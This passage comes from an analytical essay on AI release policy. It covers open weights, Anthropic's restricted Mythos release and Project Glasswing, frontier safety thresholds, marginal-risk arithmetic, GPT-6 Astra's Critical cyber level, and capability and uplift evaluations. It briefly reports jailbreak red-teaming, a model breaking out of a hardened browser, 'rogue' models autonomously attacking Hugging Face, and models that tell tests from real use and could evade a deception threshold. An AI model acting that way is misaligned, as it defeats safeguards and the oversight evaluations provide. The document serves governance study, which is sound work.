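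A rival's progress can also be a reason to stage a release, because it adds urgency to giving defenders the head start that *The Oracle's Gambit* modelled. A head start reduces the harm from the hazard itself, the 1,000 in the example, even when early users discover nothing new about the model.

### Why some people want the weights published

Defenders of open weights can accept the arithmetic but object that the example treats permanence only as a danger. Permanence also protects people who depend on a model, because no company can withdraw a downloaded copy, alter it or raise its price.

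Published weights also help research. A scientist who has them doesn't need the developer's permission to examine the model's internal workings, repeat an experiment on exactly the same system, or train altered versions to see what changes. Through an API, the scientist can run only the experiments the company allows. Solaiman, who takes the risks of openness seriously, agrees that downloadable models are better for robust research. Publishing code and data helps research further. BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, built its language model BLOOM in the open, with over 30 working groups on subjects from the choice of data to carbon emissions.

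Publishing weights may also increase competition, because many organisations that cannot afford to train a frontier model can adapt one. Özcan and colleagues report that the code-sharing site GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Evidence of the economic effects is more limited. They cite an estimate of about 2.2% of national output in the long run, but it is for open-source software in general, and they acknowledge that specific studies of open-weight AI are scarce.

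The strongest argument against keeping all advanced models behind APIs is probably political, because a few companies would then decide what everyone else may do with them. Solaiman points out that these companies are mostly in Western countries while their systems operate worldwide, and that the people AI affects most rarely work at them. Religions, cultures and laws differ on what content is acceptable, but a company that filters its model's answers has to choose one set of values, or a few, for all its users.

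Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets anyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. "Democratising" AI can mean wide use or collective control, and publication can defeat collective control because no community can enforce its rules on how people use a downloaded model. He also doubts that freely available technology mainly helps the weak. When handcuffs became widely available, they helped the police, who had the legal authority to use them. Similarly, workplace surveillance software helps employers, because employees can't install it on their bosses' computers.

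These are good replies to the claim that open weights will make power more equal, but they are less convincing against the more modest claim that open weights stop a few firms from gaining even more of it. Shevlane proposes that governments or independent bodies set the rules of access, but for the most part companies still set them. Until that changes, someone who distrusts those companies has a reasonable case for accepting some extra risk in exchange for independence, though a model that could help a small group cause mass casualties would be a very large risk to accept.

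### Tiered openness

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety. They completed the proposal in July 2025 and circulated it as a research paper in February 2026. Most models would remain open, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to its medical data. Other users could work in a sandbox, an isolated environment for experimenting with the model without receiving its weights.

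One merit of this plan is that it distinguishes among open models. Among the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, so a rule strict enough for the largest would be far too strict for the smallest.

The restricted download is the weakest tier because a single leak amounts to full publication. Every credentialed researcher must protect a file that many people want, on every computer they use. The sandbox is much safer because it is a form of structured access, but it gives up the independence that defenders of open weights care about most. The top tier requires evidence that may be very hard to produce, since users can fine-tune published weights to remove their built-in safeguards.

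The scheme also needs a common standard, which does not exist. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, but concede that the institutes have different priorities. A developer in a country without such rules could publish anyway. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may not be safe at any tier of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. It is surely some evidence about the models already published, but weak evidence about much more capable ones.

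### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic moved a line of models through most of the hosted options within a few months and published some of its reasons at each step. The first step was internal use, which began with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its behaviour before letting staff use it widely. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the review was meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

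On 7 April, six weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named ten large American companies and the Linux Foundation as launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. All of them could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse but did not block them, so that defenders could do work that looks much like an attack.

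The evidence for restricting the model came mainly from its use on real software. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. In 250 trials, Anthropic also gave the model a set of crashes in an older version of Firefox and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred earlier attempts. Mythos Preview did it far more reliably, although nearly all its successes used the same two bugs and the test left out some of the browser's defences.

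Standard benchmarks helped less. The model solved every challenge Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, which showed that the set had become too easy.

Anthropic imposed the restriction, the most cautious part of this release, at its own discretion. A footnote in the system card states that the decision does not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic's assessment under that policy found that catastrophic risks remained low. The company could presumably have decided otherwise without breaking its policy.

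Outsiders disagreed about whether the restriction was worthwhile. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Willison said the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could already do much of what Anthropic feared, and withholding the model protected people much less. Anthropic's comparisons with its own earlier models can't settle whether he is right.

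An update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Repairs were much slower. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects by that date, but only 97 of the findings (about 6%) had confirmed fixes. This count may miss repairs that partners made to their own products. Still, a head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix vulnerabilities, and these figures suggest that most of those disclosed to open-source projects remained unfixed.

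Anthropic widened access anyway, announcing in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that about 150 more organisations would join after meeting security requirements. The partners' results are decent evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but weaker evidence about whether it would be safe with unvetted users.

The public release came on 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months before it began selling a public version. Mythos Preview itself stayed restricted. Anthropic released a new model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, for trusted partners.

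This time the evidence concerned the safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5, and when they detect a risky subject, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company had also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user use the model as if it had no safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief period of testing.

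That last result deserves more weight than the 1,000 hours, because a skilled team made progress quickly and real attackers have no deadline. Anthropic argued that any remaining jailbreak would be slow and costly enough for the company to detect it before anyone used it at scale, and it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help with detection. The case for release therefore rested partly on monitoring that had not yet been tested in public use. The partners' experience added little to that case, because they had worked without the blocking that the public version depends on.

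Anthropic reversed its hosted release on 12 June, disabling both models for all customers after a US government directive (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). It could not have done this with published weights. The event also illustrates the defenders' point about dependence, because customers who had built on Fable 5 lost it within hours for a reason unrelated to their own conduct.

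Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the government lifted its controls. In October it made access more systematic by opening three tiers for security professionals. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer pair that follows the same pattern, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. The same weights now have several positions on Solaiman's gradient, which gives each system only one. Under the plan Anthropic announced in June, an approved biologist would get a version with the biology safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards still in place.

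## Risk thresholds and marginal risk

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview although no rule, including its own published policy on catastrophic risk, required it to. Frontier safety policies rely on thresholds, which are limits that a developer sets in advance. If a model crosses one, the developer must add safeguards or hold back. The main alternative is to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it would add to what people can already do. A developer that follows a threshold may withhold a model when anyone can already download its equivalent. Looking only at marginal risk may lead a developer to release a very dangerous model because the previous one was nearly as dangerous.

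### Capability and risk

People often call any of these limits a "risk threshold", but there are two kinds. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in hospital software without human help. A risk threshold in the strict sense concerns the harm the developer expects, which depends on its likelihood and severity. A very capable model on an isolated computer may pose less risk than a weaker one that millions of people have.

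For deliberate misuse, the expected harm over a year is roughly a product of four numbers:

expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Capability tests mostly help estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. They don't measure how many people want to attack hospitals or how often those people would try. A developer with a true risk threshold has to estimate all four numbers.

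Such estimates can be very poor. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by the firm Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that an accidental release from a laboratory would cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Critics still disputed the study's assumptions. If a regulator had set the limit at one pandemic in 5,000 years, this estimate could not have shown whether laboratories met it.

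Most companies therefore use capability as a stand-in for risk. They then don't have to publish an estimate of how likely harm is, but they still have to judge how likely it is. A developer that restricts a model because it could help novices make a known weapon has assumed that enough novices would try.

### What the companies' policies require

Of the twelve policies that METR compared, only those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds. Eight give conditions for halting a model's development, a more demanding commitment than withholding a finished model. The risks that the policies most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Cohere's policy is quite different, covering harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

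OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a threshold leads to a decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this document as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The procedure works like this:

1. OpenAI chooses which dangers to track. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capability must be measurable. The harm must also be new, in the sense that nobody could cause it in the same way without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement currently qualify.
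2. It sets two thresholds for each danger. "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it may open an unprecedented one.
3. It runs automated tests with scores set in advance, and adds deeper studies where necessary. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.
4. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.
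5. The advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one covers automated research. For each, Anthropic separately lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. None covers cyberattacks, which is probably why the policy did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

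Google DeepMind sets its "Critical Capability Levels" by tracing the main ways a model could cause severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. Its level for weapons of mass destruction is close to a true risk threshold because it refers to additional expected harm.

| Developer | Threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons | What the developer compares the model with |
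|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | The model enables people with basic technical training to create known threats | The tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic (novel weapons) | The model lets a well-resourced team do without one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind (first level) | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

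These thresholds differ even where companies worry about the same thing. Anthropic would count AI research as dramatically accelerated if AI contributions plausibly doubled the pace of progress. OpenAI would apply its Critical level if a research agent surpassed human scientists, or if a new generation of models took a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and that pace lasted several months. A tripling of the pace would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's threshold for speed.

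### The Berkeley thresholds

The report by Raman and colleagues comes from the University of California, Berkeley, and acknowledges support from CSET's Foundational Research Grants. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies had promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. The researchers wanted to give both the companies and governments a template for doing so. They published a first draft in November 2024, held a roundtable and a workshop with people from industry, government and universities, and finished the report in February 2025.

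The Berkeley researchers define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality or the economy, or of an unwelcome change in a society's values. The harm can come from misuse or malfunction, or build up through a chain of smaller failures. This is much broader than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit that definition, whereas the researchers' eight categories include persuasion, discrimination and economic disruption.

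| Risk | Recommended threshold (some of those in Raman and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals |
| Cyberattacks | The model has enough expertise to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks |
| Autonomy | The model can copy itself or its weights to other machines, or substantially accelerates research in AI and other sensitive fields |
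| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive the people testing it |
| Economic disruption | AI could displace so many jobs, without adequate mitigation, that large groups have no means to subsist |

A developer can test whether a model helps with weapons before releasing it, but can hardly test whether it will impoverish large groups of people. The threshold for economic disruption is therefore more useful to a government watching the labour market than to a company deciding on a release.

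Raman and colleagues set their thresholds low because tests can miss abilities and users can often get around safeguards. They recommend acting when a model adds substantially to the danger rather than waiting until the danger is severe. They call this aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds. For models whose weights the developer plans to publish, they suggest a limit about halfway to human expertise.

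The weapons threshold has the most detailed rules. A model poses an intolerable risk if it does any of the following at any stage of an attack:

- It raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy or completeness of the attacker's plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale.
- It takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert performance, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

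The 25-point rules are less cautious than they look. Suppose an attack has five stages, the number OpenAI uses in its biological tests, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each. The novice completes all five about 3% of the time. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 70%, the novice completes all five about 17% of the time, more than five times as often. The model still stays under the 25-point limit, because the gain is only 20 points at each stage and about 14 overall. It would reach the halfway rule's limit if experts complete each stage no more than 90% of the time. The halfway rule seems better because it measures progress towards dangerous competence.

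Measurement error is another difficulty. Raman and colleagues say a developer can compare either its best estimate or the top of the uncertainty range with the limit. If a test finds a gain of 15 points, give or take 12, and the limit lies between 15 and 27, the model passes on the best estimate but fails at the top of the range. They recommend a larger study in such cases, which is sensible but adds delay just when the company wants to release.

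The threshold for deception is based on whether a model can tell a test from real use, which is an indirect sign of deception. The researchers propose treating a model as an intolerable risk if it does so correctly at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, unless there is strong evidence that it is safe. They have low confidence in the 60% figure and admit that a deceptive model could evade the threshold by answering at random. Some current models can already make the distinction, so applying the threshold strictly might stop a good deal of frontier development.

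Raman and colleagues argue that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. Anthropic, by contrast, commits to explaining whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Whether benefits should count depends largely on where the threshold is set. Few people would accept a high chance of a pandemic in return for better software, but the Berkeley thresholds are set much earlier, when the danger may still be small and the benefits large. Raman and colleagues partly concede this when they write that some thresholds should lead to stronger safeguards rather than an immediate halt. They also oppose letting companies set the thresholds, and cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to do so.

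### Marginal risk, step by step

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for assessing how much a published model adds to existing dangers. The framework borrows from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of specifying who might attack a system and how. The six steps below apply the framework to a proposal to publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking.

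1. Name the threat. Criminals with little skill use the model to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom. "Cyber misuse" would be too vague to measure.
2. Estimate the existing risk. The same criminals already attack hospitals with stolen passwords and software they have bought.
3. List the existing defences, such as backups, software updates and police work. Many of these work just as well against an attack that an AI helped to write.
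4. Look for evidence of added risk. In one kind of test, some people attempt parts of the attack with the model and others do so with only the tools already available.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new danger. Software suppliers could use the model to find the same flaws, although Project Glasswing's early results suggest that fixing them takes much longer.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Nobody knows how many would-be attackers hold back only because they lack the skill.

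With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this.

| Situation | Actors | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 50 | 4 | 5% | $2 million | $20 million |
| After the release | 60 | 5 | 8% | $2 million | $48 million |
| After the release, if suppliers also use the model to fix flaws | 60 | 5 | 5% | $2 million | $30 million |
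| Before the release, if a rival has already published a similar model | 60 | 5 | 7.5% | $2 million | $45 million |

In the simplest case, the release adds $28 million a year in harm. None of the four numbers rises by more than 60%, but the harm more than doubles because the increases multiply. A developer that considered only the higher chance of success would predict an increase of $12 million, less than half of the $28 million.

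The model adds $10 million if suppliers fix flaws quickly, and only $3 million if a rival has already published something similar. A capability threshold would treat both cases the same as the original one, because the model is equally dangerous in all three.

Another limitation, which better numbers would not remove, is that the method uses averages, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of $28 billion in damage counts the same as a certain loss of $28 million. Many people would pay much more to avoid the first, and thresholds for catastrophe are one way to respect that preference.

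### How the baseline drifts

Suppose developers accept any release that adds no more than 10% to the risk left by the previous one. If each release uses the full allowance, the risk will be about 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases (1.1^10) and 6.7 times after twenty. Each decision looks reasonable, but together they produce an increase that developers would probably have rejected at the start.

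Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope" and consider it especially dangerous for open weights. A company can withdraw a hosted model, so a model available today may not stay in the baseline. Anthropic, for example, disabled Claude Fable 5 three days after its public release. If another developer had published a model's weights during those three days on the grounds that Fable 5 was already available, the weights would have stayed public after that justification no longer applied.

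One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 for biological threats, Anthropic suggests the AI models of 2023 for novel weapons, and Google DeepMind uses a hypothetical world without generative AI. Measured against 2021, ten small increases in risk add up to a large, visible one. But as models improve, nearly all of them will be far more helpful than the tools of 2021. A developer applying the threshold would then keep its safeguards on every model, which is useful, but the threshold would no longer help it distinguish an ordinary release from an exceptional one.

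Defenders of marginal analysis rightly argue that relying on fixed thresholds alone can make the world worse off, because such thresholds ignore what rivals have released. In the hospital example, a developer that withholds its model after a rival has published a similar one prevents $3 million of harm a year but gives up all the model's benefits, including any help it would give the hospitals.

But this reply takes the rival's release as given, and the rival can reason in the same way. If two developers are about to publish similar models, each can say that the other will publish anyway, so its own release adds only $3 million. Together they add $28 million, and neither accepts responsibility for most of it. Marginal analysis suits a company that cannot influence its competitors, but it is a poor fit for a government, which can restrain both developers.

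A developer could also combine the two methods by reporting total risk against a fixed date and using the marginal calculation to choose among its available options. The fixed-date comparison would show the drift in risk, even if no single company could stop it.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

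These are real constraints, but they don't prevent drift. The word "meaningfully" allows an increase of 10%, and then another. If the rival has almost no safeguards, staying ahead of it requires little. In ordinary decisions, OpenAI's advisory group also considers the baseline risk from competitors' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require a public announcement when it does so.

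Anthropic plans to maintain its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons whatever other companies do, but it doesn't promise to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry on its own. If it relies partly on a marginal risk argument while risk across the industry is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also commits to saying when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is small. This helps prevent total risk from building up unnoticed through small additions.

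Meta's wording has a similar effect without mentioning competitors. Its thresholds, as METR quotes them, depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already enabled the same catastrophe, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

A model crosses OpenAI's threshold for Critical cybersecurity capability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached this level.

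On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), by 18 August the company had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs remained paused, and others continued under the new controls. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

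On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. It released the model two days later with the most advanced cybersecurity features restricted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the release's protections as significantly strengthened. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards might flag some legitimate work.

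Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads "halt". On a generous reading, the new controls were the missing standard, and OpenAI stopped all work that fell short of it. OpenAI could also argue that the rule did not strictly apply until 1 September, because before then it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. On a stricter reading, development should have stopped completely until OpenAI had written the standard down. OpenAI did not call the new controls a Critical standard in either August announcement, and on 18 August it still described revising the framework as future work. The stricter reading is closer to the text. Still, OpenAI slowed down at considerable cost and, as a cautious developer should, acted on a suspicion without waiting 25 days for confirmation.

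People also disagree about whether an earlier model had already crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes an expert who thought that, on a plain reading, they had met it. The models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But the threshold requires flaws of all severity levels, which leaves room for argument. OpenAI had classed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and it said that Astra took no part in the attack. If informed people can't apply the threshold to an actual attack, the company has a lot of freedom to decide when it has crossed it.

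Astra very probably exceeds the Berkeley threshold for cyberattacks as well, since it can develop new ways to exploit unknown flaws. It isn't clear that this would have prevented the release. Raman and colleagues want some thresholds to apply regardless of safeguards, because users can often defeat them. But they also suggest a more adaptive approach to cyberattacks than to biological weapons, since a software patch is usually quicker and cheaper than a physical defence against a disease.

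### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

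*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports two main reasons for the policy change. First, if Anthropic paused while others carried on, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Second, the old policy discouraged Anthropic from honestly declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

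The argument about competition is plausible, but Anthropic made the change before it had to. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation described there "has not yet arisen". The argument also depends on a pause by one leading company having little effect on the others. A pause might have put pressure on them or on governments, though nobody can be confident of that.

Requiring a halt at a risk threshold also gives a company a reason not to declare that a model has reached it. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a partial test of this incentive. OpenAI declared the Critical level even though its framework required a halt at that level, so such a rule does not always prevent disclosure. But it made the declaration only after it had built the safeguards that would let it proceed, and two days before the release. Anthropic's new approach probably makes it easier for the company to admit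 that a model is dangerous, but outsiders know less about what the company will do after such an admission.

Supporters and critics also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose author takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The company had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter answers that the old text read as an unconditional promise, and that moving to a conditional one is a massive change. The defence shows that the old pledge was weaker than many readers believed, but not that the new policy is as strong. A company that breaks a clear promise has to explain itself in public, and the new policy leaves Anthropic with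 less to explain if it changes course.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both limited to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

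Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless. A pause would set Anthropic back most in such a race, and the danger could also be greatest then. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not committed to doing so.

The promises also depend on a threshold that Anthropic has revised twice since February, in April and July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles keep the overall pace of progress constant or slowing. A company could therefore come to rely on AI for much of its research without triggering either promise.

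## Capability evaluations and safety cases

A threshold has no effect until somebody shows that a model has or hasn't crossed it. Developers rely for this mostly on capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, especially of what could cause severe harm. But a score is not yet a reason to release anything. Suppose a model solves 3 of 40 hacking problems and its developer concludes that the release is safe. The developer has then made at least four assumptions:

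1. The test drew out everything the model can do.
2. A model that fails these problems would also fail at real attacks.
3. Nobody will make the model much better at hacking after its release.
4. Any remaining risk is small enough to accept.

The test score is not evidence for any of these assumptions. A safety case is a document in which the developer states such assumptions and gives evidence for each. Weaknesses in the tests cause much of the difficulty in writing one.

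A low score on an easy task can rule out a risk, but a high score on the same task doesn't show that the risk exists. A model that can't write a short working program won't be able to hack into a bank, but plenty of harmless programmers can write one. Anthropic's tests of whether Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, could help people make biological weapons were inconclusive. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the model advised novices more effectively than earlier models had in internal tests. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it could not exclude the possibility. Anthropic sensibly released the model under stricter safeguards, which it could relax if further testing allowed.

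### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of capability evaluation. A developer asks the model hundreds of questions with known answers and counts how many it gets right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts with PhDs scored 69.7% and OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.7%, according to Coefficient Giving. The best earlier model had scored 56%. Question sets are good for comparing models and measuring knowledge, but they don't show whether a model can carry out a long project, or whether a person could do so using its answers.

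In an agent task, the model gets a goal, a computer and some tools, and works without help. This tests planning and recovery from mistakes as well as knowledge. One example is Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that Claude Mythos Preview later exhausted. Its hardest problems take people days. But such problems are usually tidier than real attacks, because the builder has planted a flaw and nobody is defending the system. Coefficient Giving points out that Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and doesn't directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown flaws.

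In expert red-teaming, skilled people try to make a model do something harmful or to defeat its safeguards. Unlike a fixed test, they can change their approach as they learn. A single success proves that the harmful act is possible, as when experts and GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser. A failed attempt proves much less because the result depends on who tried and for how long. With Claude Fable 5, AISI quickly made progress towards a universal jailbreak although other testers had found none. Red-teaming also can't reliably estimate how often a model or its safeguards would fail in ordinary use.

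A human uplift trial compares what people achieve with a model and without it. Researchers assign volunteers to the two groups at random, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. This is the most direct evidence on marginal risk, at least for the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is one of the four numbers in the hospital example. These trials are also slow and expensive. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks meant to require similar skills, and someone has to argue that they do.

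All four kinds of test usually measure ability. Developers also test conduct, meaning what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. An agent that can delete a customer's database is useful if it does so only on request but dangerous if it sometimes decides to do so by itself, and tests of ability will not show which is the case.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran an uplift trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The main outcome was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks.

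Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%) did. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing living cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered that chance somewhat or more than doubled it.

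The study had too few successes to rule out that the models helped. By a standard calculation, the true rate of completing the sequence could be anywhere from about 9 percentage points lower with the models to 6 points higher, and the upper end would nearly double the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

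The interval for a single task is even less informative about a whole project. If someone must complete three tasks in a row and a model multiplies the chance at each by 1.4, it multiplies the chance of completing all three by 2.7. At the two ends of the interval, the figures are 0.4 and 18. (This is only an illustration. Someone who succeeds at one task is probably more likely to succeed at the next, and no success rate can exceed 100%.)

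A developer could compare the trial's results with the Berkeley researchers' limit, a gain of 25 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success. The trial comfortably excludes a gain that large for the whole sequence. For growing cells, the best estimate is a gain of 13.5 points, which is within the limit, but the uncertainty range extends to about 29 points, which is above it.

In late 2025, a developer with a comparable model could reasonably have used the trial to argue that a public release would not let large numbers of novices do this work in the time the volunteers had. The trial did not include trained biologists or well-funded teams, so the developer could not have used it to argue that the model was safe in their hands. A developer cannot apply the result to a model from late 2026 without separate evidence that the newer model is not much more helpful. The trial also suggests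 that scores on biology questions overstate what a novice can do in the lab, which is useful to know when evaluating later models.

### How much a clean record allows

Developers often report that a model completed some number of runs without a serious failure. After n independent runs with no such failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if a failure occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

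| Runs without a failure | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Failures this would mean in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer that has seen only 300 runs, all without a failure, can't rule out 10,000 failures in a million sessions, though the true failure rate may well be zero. A popular model can reach a million sessions very quickly.

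The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, which is often false. If the 300 runs are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the model behaves the same way whenever it meets a given scenario, the developer has only 30 independent observations and the limit rises to about 10%. The problem is worse for deliberate misuse, because an attacker searches for a request that works and then repeats it, rather than sending requests at random. An average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

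Longer sessions also give a model more chances to fail. If something goes wrong in one step out of 10,000, a session of ten steps fails about 0.1% of the time and a session of 1,000 steps about 9.5%. After its tests missed failures in a long-running model in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that a test should match the mix and length of the tasks people will give the model. It also found that models that improved on tests built from those failures behaved more safely in real use.

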